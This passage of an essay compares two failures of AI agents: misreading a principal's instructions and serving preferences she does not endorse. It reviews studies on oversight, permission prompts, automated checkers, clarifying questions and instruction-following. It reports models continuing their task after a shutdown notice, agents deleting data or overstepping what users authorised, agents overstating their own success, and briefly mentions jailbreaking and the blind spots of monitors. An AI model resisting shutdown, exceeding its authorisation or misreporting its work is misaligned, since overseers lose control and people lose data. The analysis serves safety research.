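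In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for something similar in 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to flag conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, or take over her moral judgements or decisions that ought to reflect her values. In some, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them. Users appeared to send the messages unchanged, and some later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

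Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these two figures a likely minimum, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000.

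In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more approval than average. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues say a change in who gave feedback could explain this. The ratings support the worry that people keep choosing what they may later reject, but they don't settle it, because a user may sincerely want to defer to an assistant. A message that "wasn't me" could also result from the assistant misreading what the user wanted to say. The study covers single conversations, so it can't show whether the harm lasts for years.

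Ranking systems add to the concern about scale. The audits of Twitter and X found that one algorithm departed from what many users said they wanted or valued, while a misreading on the owner's server usually affects her, her staff and her customers.

A misreading ends sooner if someone notices it. The person who gave the instruction would readily reject the mistake, but she can't do so until she knows about it. If the agent deletes archive-old, nobody may notice until a customer asks for a record. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, they had not noticed anything.

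Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how closely people watch agents. In Claude Code, half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. So users catch some mistakes while the agent is working. But experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and the data don't show how long unnoticed mistakes lasted.

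### Why irreversible acts matter so much

Quick correction helps little if the agent has already done damage that can't be undone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this in a version of their model where a person checks the agent at regular intervals and can switch it off. If the agent might do any amount of damage between two checks, the person's safest choice is never to start it. Regular checks can guarantee an improvement only under extra assumptions, including that the agent doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time the person takes to react.

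A rough formula brings the considerations together:

$$\text{expected harm} = N\,p\,(L + cT)$$

*N* is the number of principals and *p* is the probability that a failure affects each of them in a given period. *L* is the irreversible loss, *c* is the harm per working day while the failure continues, and *T* is the number of working days before somebody stops it.

If the agent deletes archive-old, there is no backup, and the staff need 500 hours to rebuild the records, *L* is 500 hours, and it hardly matters whether the owner notices in a minute or a month. The morning reports about Tom have an *L* of zero and take half an hour a day, so they would have to continue for 1,000 working days, or about four years, to do as much harm. If a backup cut the recovery time to five hours, the reports would do as much harm as the deletion in two weeks.

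The number of people affected can reverse the result again. Suppose that one in 20 of 1,000 owners gets such reports for a year of 250 working days. Together they lose 6,250 hours, about as much as 12 or 13 owners would lose if agents destroyed their archives. If only one owner in 200 gets the reports, the total loss is about the same as from one or two destroyed archives. These figures are invented, and hours of work leave out most of what matters about a grudge or a customer's lost records. But the example shows that the answer depends on rates and durations, which researchers know least about.

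Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the sampled actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these estimates by looking at each action in isolation, and many of the irreversible actions were probably what the principal wanted.

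Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. They surely aren't, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails, while one that tidies code may send none. The principals most at risk from a misreading are therefore those whose agents regularly take irreversible actions.

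### Comparing the two failures

| | Misreading | Serving unendorsed preferences | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequent in tests with deliberately vague instructions, unknown in ordinary work | Signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018% of chatbot conversations | Some evidence on each, but no common measure |
| Size of one loss | Up to a whole company's data | Often small, occasionally severe | Documented cases for the largest losses, judgement for typical ones |
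| Reversibility | Depends on the act and on backups | The product is easy to change, but lost time and damaged relationships may be permanent | An estimate for agents' actions in general, judgement for the contrast |
| Time to detection | Short if the result is visible, long if it is not | Possibly years | Mostly judgement, with some support from users' ratings |
| People affected | Usually one principal and those who depend on her, more if copies repeat the error | Potentially everybody who uses a popular product | Audits of ranking systems, but judgement about copies of agents |

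The evidence on likelihood is the weakest part of this comparison, although the numbers look precise. Researchers wrote the test instructions to be unclear, whereas Sharma and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations with a chatbot that mostly gives advice, so dividing one rate by the other would be meaningless. A useful comparison would follow the same agents and principals over many months and record both kinds of failure, the harm each one caused, and when the principal found out.

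On present evidence, misreading probably deserves more concern when an agent can take irreversible actions for one principal, because a single error can do all the damage before the principal sees it. When a product learns from the choices of huge numbers of people, serving unendorsed preferences is probably the greater concern, because each choice can prolong the failure. These are judgements about where the largest risks lie, and the evidence doesn't show that either problem is worse overall or that the two are equally serious.

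### Is obedience more dangerous than rebellion?

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that AI that obeys too well may be more dangerous than AI that rebels. It contrasts two film machines, HAL 9000, which kills its crew to protect its mission, and Skynet, which attacks humanity to preserve itself. Its reasons are that people are bad at specifying what they want, and that AI systems pursue badly specified goals at a scale and speed people can't match.

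The commentary gives three examples. High-frequency trading programs triggered a market crash by optimising for speed and profit. YouTube's recommendation system promoted controversy and misinformation because they increased engagement. Military simulations suggest that a drone might disable a communication link that prevents it from completing its mission.

Even as the commentary describes them, these are different failures. The traders wanted speed and profit, so their programs did what they meant, but no program's objective took the harm of a crash into account. YouTube got the engagement it asked for, but its viewers may have got videos they would rather not have watched, which is closer to serving unendorsed preferences. The drone is the best candidate for a misreading, since a commander who orders a mission assumes she can still call it off. But that example is a simulation of what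 drones may do, so it doesn't show that such harm has occurred.

HAL is an odd symbol of obedience. The commentary begins and ends with HAL refusing an order in its best-known line, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that". HAL puts its mission above the people instructing it, much as some models kept solving maths problems after a notice that they were about to be shut down. Obedience in the ordinary sense includes stopping when told to, which lets people correct an agent's misreadings.

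None of the three examples involves rebellion, so they can't show whether it is worse than misreading. They suggest that badly specified objectives already cause harm, which is a claim about likelihood. An agent with a hidden goal could do the same things and would also have a reason to conceal them and resist correction, so a single case of rebellion would probably be more dangerous. Brookings could still be right that misspecified goals do more harm in total, if they are much more common than hidden ones. Its commentary weakens the contrast by describing misaligned optimisation as the core problem in both.

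It also claims that agents make decisions too quickly for human oversight to be possible. Anthropic's figures, published four months later, don't fit such a general claim, because a person appeared to be involved in 73% of the sampled actions. However, someone who approves prompts without reading them provides little oversight, and the command that erased PocketOS's data took nine seconds. Whether a person can step in depends on the action and on whether the agent has to wait for an answer before taking it.

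## Inferring the intended goal, asking, and limiting actions

An agent that might misread its principal can try harder to infer what she means, ask her, or work under limits that keep its mistakes small. Programmers wrote software that guessed what people meant long before language models existed, and one early program shows how guessing can go wrong.

Warren Teitelman wrote a function called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which corrected errors in typed commands. He built it around his own typing mistakes, so it often miscorrected other people's. According to the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, he also added such a feature to the command interpreter at the research centre Xerox PARC. A user there typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the program displayed a message that it was treating the command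 as `delete *`, which covers every file on the disk, and began deleting. The user stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

The user had typed what he meant, and the right response was to do nothing. When the command matched no files, the program apparently assumed a typing error and looked for a similar command that matched some. It told him its guess but didn't wait for a reply. The story is closer to folklore than to an incident report. FOLDOC, a dictionary of computing, also includes it but cites the Jargon File, so it isn't independent confirmation.

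### Treating a stated objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose a more careful way for an agent to guess the intended goal. The agent treats a written objective as evidence about what its designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situation the designer had in mind when writing it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later comes across lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her objective does not penalise it, and a robot that follows the objective as written may drive straight in.

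The robot describes a route by its *features*, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. An objective is a list of weights that give the value of each feature. Let *s* be the weights Alice stated and *w* a set of weights she might really want. If the robot followed *s* in the setting she had in mind, its routes would have the average features *f*(*s*). Their true value would be *w* · *f*(*s*), which is each weight times its feature, added up. The method assumes that Alice tends to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in that setting:

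$$P(s \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot f(s)\big)$$

The number β sets how good the robot assumes she is at writing objectives. The robot then works backwards from the stated weights to the ones she probably wants:

$$P(w \mid s) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot f(s)\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{s'} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot f(s')\big)$$

*P*(*w*) is the robot's prior for those weights. *Z*(*w*) sums the same score over every objective *s*′ that Alice could have written. Dividing by *Z*(*w*) stops the robot from favouring a set of weights merely because it makes every route look good. The reasoning has the same form as the Rational Speech Acts model, with Alice's objective in place of a speaker's words.

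Alice's setting contains no lava, so the lava feature is always zero and its weight has no effect on the result. Suppose the robot initially gives a probability of one third to each of three values for a square of lava: −10, 0 and +10 points. Reading her objective doesn't change those probabilities.

Suppose crossing one square of lava would let the robot avoid a detour that loses 4 points. Lava is worth 0 points on average, so a robot that uses the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst weights it considers possible. Lava then counts as −10 points, and the robot takes the detour.

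In their simulations, the method reliably kept the robot out of the lava when the robot had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and nobody had told it that lava existed. It did less well when the robot first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, which left no category for lava.

This method could help the owner if she gave her storage agent its objective when the server held only throwaway databases. At that time, "free up storage" and "free up storage but keep customer records" would have led to the same deletions. When somebody later moves archive-old onto the server, the agent treats both goals as possible and leaves the archive alone. To do this, it needs information about what the server held when she wrote the objective, which a one-line request rarely includes.

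Caution can also keep an agent from doing useful things. A robot that avoids unfamiliar ground will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and the owner's agent would leave every new junk database in place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that such an agent will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

A more serious problem is that the agent can never infer a goal to which its prior gives zero probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considers only objectives that are weighted sums of these. Suppose that only red matters and the best terrain is moderately red. A positive weight on red favours the reddest terrain and a negative weight favours the least red, so no weight expresses the true goal.

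Planning for the worst case doesn't solve this, because the agent considers only the goals on its list. If none of them gives value to customer records, deleting archive-old looks harmless under all of them. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), no longer requires the true goal to be a weighted sum, but it still needs a prior over the possible goals. Shah's proposal for an outer layer that obeys simple commands such as "stop" is meant for cases where this kind of inference fails.

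### People who are not trying to teach

An agent that learns from what people do also has to decide whether they are deliberately showing it something. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may cross the grass. The robot watches a person walk along the pavement.

Suppose a robot sees a woman stay on the pavement instead of crossing the grass, and it starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden. If she is just going somewhere, she would be equally likely to take either route if the grass were allowed, so the robot should raise the probability that it is forbidden to 67%. But if she is teaching the robot, she would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot can be certain that it is forbidden. If the robot wrongly believes she is teaching, it will be certain of a rule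 that may not exist, and if it wrongly believes she is just walking, it will learn less than it could have.

Milli and Dragan prove that the first of these mistakes never costs less than the other, whatever the task. Let *H* be the person and *R* the robot. The subscript "teach" marks a person who teaches or a robot that assumes she does, and "plain" marks a person who simply pursues her goal or a robot that assumes that. *U* is how well the two do together:

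$$U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{teach}}) \ge U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{plain}}) \ge U(H_{\text{plain}}, R_{\text{plain}}) \ge U(H_{\text{plain}}, R_{\text{teach}})$$

The proof follows from the four definitions. Each robot is the best possible partner for the person it assumes, so that person can't do better with the other robot. This gives the first and last inequalities. The middle one holds because a person who teaches the plain robot does at least as well with it as a person who doesn't try to teach it.

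They then tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles for money. Reaching the goal earned them ten points, and each of three colours was either safe or lost them two points a tile. Some participants only collected points. Others knew a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. A simulated robot had to infer from each route which colours were safe.

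As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worse with people who were only collecting points than the plain robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the plain robot when people were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the participants who had been asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the plain robot's hardly changed. This doesn't explain the whole result, because a robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the plain one.

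The owner's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose she deletes one two-year-old database by hand because it happens to be at the top of the list. The agent would learn little from one deletion if it assumed she was only tidying up, but if it thinks she is giving it a demonstration, it may conclude that everything of that age should be deleted, including test-main.

Milli and Dragan show that a more accurate model of how people behave can make an agent worse at inferring what they want. Their example also applies to the owner's server. Suppose an agent has records of nine requests, three from people who wanted one database deleted and six from people who wanted several deleted.

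| Wording | Wanted one deleted | Wanted several deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "The old one" | 2 | 0 |
| "The old databases" | 1 | 2 |
| "All of them" | 0 | 4 |

In a model that matches these records exactly, a third of each group writes "the old databases". An agent that uses this model and starts from even odds concludes that the phrase has a 50% chance of meaning several. In a less accurate model, two-thirds of the people who want several deleted write the phrase, which raises the chance to 67%. This is the better answer, since two of the three people who wrote the phrase did want several deleted. The less accurate model's error about wording happens to cancel the agent's false assumption that the two groups are the same size.

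### When a question is worth asking

Asking avoids much of this guesswork, but it takes up the principal's time. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is about to make a mistake, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of a question. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the only cost is *c*. A question is therefore worthwhile when

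$$pL > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose that losing the customer records would cost the owner $40,000 and an interruption would cost her $5. The threshold for asking is a 5/40,000 chance of error, or 0.0125%, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9875% sure. Even if it is 95% sure, acting without asking carries an expected loss of $2,000, which is 400 times the cost of asking.

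| Possible loss | Ask if the chance of error is above | Expected loss for an agent that is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.0125% | $2,000 |
| $500 | 1% | $25 |
| $50 | 10% | $2.50 |

With a good backup, the loss might be only $50 of somebody's time, and the same agent should go ahead without asking. So to decide whether to ask, the agent needs to know how much a mistake would cost as well as how confident it is.

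The rule fails if the agent underestimates its chance of error. An agent that estimates a 0.01% chance calculates an expected loss of $4 on the customer records and doesn't ask. If its true chance of error is 5%, it has accepted an expected loss of $2,000 to save $5. It would also be hard to check whether an agent is reliable enough to skip the question. The threshold of 0.0125% is one mistake in 8,000 decisions. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less often than that, testers would need about 24,000 decisions in a row without a mistake.

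In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents overestimate themselves. They had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. Another copy of each model then inspected the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
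| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before any work began, Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%. With a possible loss of $400 and a $5 question, asking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 1.25%. An agent that estimates a 1% chance of failure would go ahead without asking, and if it actually fails 78% of the time, its expected loss is $312. These figures measure success at coding, and an agent can understand a request and still write a faulty program, so they don't show how overconfident agents are about what people mean. They are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's own estimate without testing it.

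The agents' estimates were too high, and they also did little to distinguish successes from failures. Given one of each, the reviewing copy gave the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Developers could correct a constant overestimate by lowering every estimate, but here that would make an agent ask more questions without helping it choose which actions to ask about.

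Telling the reviewing copy to look for faults helped somewhat. The share of failed attempts that it rated at least 70% likely to have succeeded fell from 72% to 45%. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad work. It seemed to help Gemini and Claude tell good work from bad, although Kaddour and colleagues had too few tasks to be sure.

A single confidence score combines different kinds of uncertainty. An agent may be certain how to delete a database but unsure which one the owner means. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the action and one for how much is missing from the request. If the second number reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask for clarification.

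Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. He scored each method on the share of vague requests it caught and the share of its questions that were needed. On the household tasks, separating the two doubts improved this score by an average of 73% over a single confidence figure, and by 36% over a method in which the agent also remembered its earlier doubts. On the shopping tasks, separating the doubts scored best with all five models. The share of needless questions would probably be higher in ordinary work, where fewer than half of requests are likely to be this vague. The threshold also ignores the size of the possible loss, so it is the same for a $50 mistake as for a $40,000 one.

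Matsnev lists overconfidence as a key limitation of methods that rely on a model's self-reports. An agent also can't report doubt about a condition it hasn't identified, which may be why *AM-Bench* estimated that answers would help much less with missing constraints than with missing goals.

### Making mistakes smaller

Limits on what an agent can do still work when it is confident and wrong. The owner could use several on her server.

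*Narrow permissions* give the agent access only to what the job needs. A credential that works only in the test folder protects the billing system, however the agent interprets "old", but it doesn't protect archive-old, which somebody filed among the tests. Permissions are often based on the same labels that mislead the agent. They can also be broader than their creator realises, as with the PocketOS token that Crane had made for managing web domains.

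*Reversible actions* replace a permanent step with one that somebody can undo. The server might take a database offline for a week before destroying it. If the agent removes test-main, the nightly work fails and the owner restores the database the next morning. But if it removes archive-old and no customer asks for a record that month, the server destroys it before anyone notices. The delay also postpones the storage savings. Some actions can't be made reversible, since nobody can take back an email that a customer has read.

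*Previews* show what the agent is about to do, and *confirmation* makes it wait for approval. The DWIM program gave its user a preview of sorts but didn't wait. A preview also has to contain the right facts. The owner would learn much less from a list of three database names than from one that also showed when each database was last used and what it contained.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how one product combines such limits. The agent can read and search files freely. In auto mode, it can also edit project files, because version control lets people review those changes, while riskier actions go through a separate check. Users can instead run the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the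 isolation.

### Why a click is weak evidence of consent

The same article reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that, over time, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure how often people stop the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

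Anthropic ran this study to support a product that replaces the prompts. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone working on their own server. But the decline over a session is what we would expect if people tire of approving things. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

The rule for asking assumed that a question always catches a mistake. If it catches only a share *k* of mistakes, asking is worthwhile when *kpL* > *c*. When the agent is 95% sure about the customer records, a prompt that catches 13.6% of mistakes reduces the expected loss from $2,000 to $1,728. That $272 reduction easily justifies a $5 interruption, but most of the expected loss remains. Besides taking a few seconds to click, each needless prompt makes the owner less likely to read the next one.

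This suggests asking fewer and more informative questions. For example, an agent could ask "Delete archive-old, which contains customer records?" instead of "Run this command?", so that the owner can see a reason to stop it. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because they disliked the approach, not because they saw any danger, but they were evidently reading them.

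### Checking actions automatically

If people don't read the prompts, another program can review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model decides whether to block each risky command. Anthropic designed this mode partly in response to misreadings in its incident log. In one case, an engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the engineer may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

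Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary commands from its employees, and the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what a user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but, much like the agent it was supposed to stop, misread the user as having consented to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

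In the later study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

She and colleagues give the checker a more definite procedure. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, applies *provenance analysis*, which traces where something came from. Before an action that would change anything outside the agent, it uses a language model to answer three questions:

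- Does the chosen tool serve a step of what the user asked for?
- Can it trace each value in the command, such as a name or an amount, to the request or to earlier results?
- Does the available information justify only one action?

The model answers the last question without seeing the agent's proposed action, which keeps it from inventing reasons for a choice already made. With "Delete the old test databases", the agent chose the right tool and found the name test-main in a real list. But the request could just as well mean deleting only test-2024, so the system blocks the command and the agent can ask the owner what she meant.

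They compared this with simply asking a language model whether an action fitted the user's intent, and averaged the results over 11 models.

| Measure | Simple check | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified runs it allowed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Unjustified runs it allowed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful runs it interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |
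| Justified runs it interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The largest improvement came on Agent-SafetyBench, where She and colleagues had chosen requests with missing information, the problem the third question is designed to catch. On WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors, ProvenanceGuard did no better than the simple check when it ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Needless interruptions rose from 10.9% to 14.5%. The rise was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. The extra steps raised the average cost per case from $0.003 to $0.011.

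ProvenanceGuard checks each action against the agent's plan, so it can approve a sensible step in a plan based on a misreading of the user. It doesn't check text the agent writes, such as the body of an email. It can also trace an action to false evidence. If the owner writes "Delete everything in the test folder", a listing that shows archive-old in that folder fully supports deleting it.

The two checkers also handle tool results differently. ProvenanceGuard reads them, so it can check whether the agent found a name in a real list or made it up. Anthropic's checker can't do this, because Anthropic withholds tool results from it in case they contain malicious instructions. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the checker to approve something. She and colleagues deal only with mistakes, so their tests don't show how ProvenanceGuard would handle a file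 written to deceive it.

### What helps against unendorsed preferences

Some of these remedies also protect the owner from an agent that acts on wishes she has but rejects. The table compares three errors by the agent: deleting test-main because it is "old", deleting test-tom because part of her wants her colleague's work gone, and sending her another morning report on his mistakes because she always opens these reports.

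| Remedy | test-main | test-tom | Another report |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence of what she does | Helps, because the log shows that the company uses it | May make it worse, because her mail contains more angry drafts | Makes it worse, because she opens every report |
| A question that names the act | Helps | Usually helps, because she would have to approve it openly | Helps little if she says yes each morning |
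| Narrow permissions | Help if they exclude databases in use | Help if they exclude her colleagues' work | No effect if the agent may send her messages |
| Delayed deletion | Helps, because the nightly work fails | Helps if Tom notices in time | No effect on the time she loses |
| A provenance check | Helps, because "old" has more than one reading | Helps, unless she asks for the deletion by name | Helps only if she never asked for reports |

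Inferring the intended goal is the least reliable of these protections against a preference the owner doesn't endorse. Inverse reward design assumes that people write objectives that lead to what they want, and its equations don't distinguish a wish the owner stands by from one she is ashamed of. If she wrote an objective while angry with Tom, the method could accurately infer what she wanted in her anger.

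A direct question works better when the user has to put what she wants into words. In the die-roll experiment, far more people were honest when they had to write out each report than when they set a dial. But some still wrote dishonest rules. A user who would rather not know how her agent gets results may also prefer an agent that never asks.

Most of these safeguards would not stop the morning reports, because each report is harmless, permitted and welcome when it arrives. The agent would do better to ask about the routine than about the next report. At the end of the month, it could tell her that she has spent ten hours on the reports and ask whether to keep sending them.

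## How far an agent should go beyond the words

If an agent asks about every gap in an instruction, people stop reading its questions. It therefore has to settle most gaps itself, and somebody must decide how freely it may add to the principal's words or subtract from them. Some writers want the agent to stay close to the words, while others want it to work from the purpose behind them. The same question has long arisen in law about human agents.

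### The case for staying close to the words

If an agent follows its principal's words, she can predict what it will do from what she typed, and check its work by comparing a list of deletions with her instruction. If the agent works from her purposes instead, she also has to find out which purposes it has inferred, and the same instruction may lead to different deletions as the agent gets more information about her.

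Staying close to the words also leaves decisions with the owner. She may have reasons for paying a high storage bill that she has never told anyone. An agent that deletes old logs because it thinks she would be better off without the expense takes that decision away from her. It may also be hard to correct, because it can assume that it understands her complaint better than she does. Anthropic's automatic checker made a milder version of this mistake when it wrongly concluded that users had consented to dangerous actions.

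In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd uses similar reasons to support a proposal for much more powerful systems. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and directs its own learning. He thinks developers will probably build the first AGIs to follow instructions rather than to promote human values, and that this is the better choice. Nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a system that would act on them far into the future. People who can keep giving instructions can work out what they want along the way, and can order the system to stop, to tell the truth about itself and to explain how it would interpret a command.

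Herd calls his target "do what I mean and check". The system learns what people tend to mean by their words and aims to do that, rather than taking the words literally or trying to find out what people want at some deeper level. He doesn't want it to aim at being helpful either, since it would then decide for itself what counts as help.

His model is a good employee. The first time her boss asks her to prepare some reports, she confirms with him which ones she will prepare, where she will get the information and when she will finish. If he tells her to increase sales of one product, she avoids a plan that would take customers from another. Even if she is quite certain that he longs for a holiday, she asks before clearing his calendar for a month. If he tells her to create a European division, she shows him possible plans before committing the budget to one.

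An agent like this would tell the owner that it had found three candidates and that test-main ran last night, and it would propose deleting only test-2024. It would do the same if it had correctly guessed that she wanted a smaller bill.

The checking matters a great deal. Herd roughly guessed in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, but an owner who orders ten deletions a week couldn't accept one misreading in ten. Checking may still catch too few errors for the proposal to work, since the testers in Anthropic's study let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. Herd's employee, however, presents a plan in plain language, which people seem to read more carefully than a stream of permission prompts.

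### Problems that Herd raises himself

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) was less confident that the approach would be easy but more confident that developers would try it. Developers already train models to follow instructions, and would probably not release one that often failed to do so. Herd described four problems that could remain even if this training basically worked.

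An agent trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anybody from replacing that instruction. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody gives it a different goal. Herd's best remedy is to make the agent care most about the next instruction it will receive, but such an agent would resist shutdown, because it couldn't receive instructions afterwards. He therefore suggests standing orders in a fixed order of priority: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. Google DeepMind's experiment gives the idea some support, because Gemini 2.5 Pro always accepted shutdown once the prompt ranked it above everything else, though its task of collecting maths problems was an easy test.

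Another problem is deciding who the principal is. The agent has to recognise her, handle conflicting orders from a group, and know what to do if she dies or somebody impersonates her. *Jailbreaking*, the use of specially worded prompts to get round a model's restrictions, makes this worse. Herd assumes that skilled users can jailbreak every current language model. Training that puts more weight on obedience could also make a model readier to obey strangers. A former employee who knew the right prompt could get an agent that follows instructions perfectly to delete archive-old from the owner's server.

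Even when the agent knows who is in charge, its safety depends on that person, who may give foolish or malicious orders. The danger grows as more people control powerful systems. In the die-roll experiments, most language models complied almost every time a principal wanted full cheating. Herd thinks the most realistic way to limit the number of powerful systems is for governments to take control of AGI early.

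Finally, developers train models for several things at once, including following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. Herd expects these aims to compete, with results that are hard to predict in a system that remembers its own conclusions. As a small example, the agent on the server might decide once that "old" means "created more than a year ago" and save this as a note. It would then apply that definition to every later order, although the owner never gave it and may never see it.

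One reader of the 2025 essay objected that training models to refuse bad requests only teaches them a reflex. The reader argued that as requests become more complex, no list of forbidden actions will be long enough. A model will then have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and applying them well. Herd agreed that developers might mix the two approaches, and that the values could come to dominate by accident or on purpose. He had assumed that developers would give instructions priority over values, because otherwise they could lose the ability to correct the system.

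The two approaches may not be entirely separate. To know what the owner means by "old", an agent needs to know a good deal about what matters to her. A perfect interpreter of her instructions would need an almost complete picture of her values. It would still differ from an agent that pursues those values directly, because it would leave her storage alone until she asked for something.

Herd concludes that he would probably still choose instruction-following for the first AGI, though he protests that nobody should be building one yet. He hopes that people could then use the system to help solve the harder problem of values. Competing governments and systems that resist replacement orders matter little in a database clean-up in 2026, but unclear authority and remembered definitions can already cause trouble there.

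### The case for reading by purpose

In 1839, Francis Lieber tried to write out everything that a housekeeper means when she hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, lists eight things that common sense and good faith tell the servant:

1. He should go now, or as soon as his other work allows, or at the usual hour tomorrow if she asks in the evening.
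2. The money is for the meat and is not a present.
3. He should buy the kind and cut that the household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best meat available at a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, rather than somewhere needlessly far away.
6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should bring the meat home without adding anything unpleasant or harmful to it.
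8. The meat is for the family, not for him.

Even if the housekeeper had said all this aloud, she could still have been misunderstood, because each condition needs further conditions. "A fair price" depends on the market that day, and "the usual butcher" may be closed. Lieber mentions nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he is so anxious to speak clearly that he never manages to ask for food.

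He goes further and claims that adding more and more specifications makes a text more obscure. A later editor of his book added a legal case in support. In 1838 a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer and killed a fireman, Andrew Brown. The coroner's jury described the event in great detail, down to the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of burning cinders. The court still found two fatal defects in its account, because the jury had dated Brown's presence on board but had not given a time for the explosion or his death.

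Experiments with AI agents support the first of Lieber's claims better than the second. No instruction can include every condition, but including an important one can help a great deal. The agents in *AM-Bench* nearly always followed restrictions stated in their instructions and usually broke unstated ones, although misleading tool descriptions explain part of the difference.

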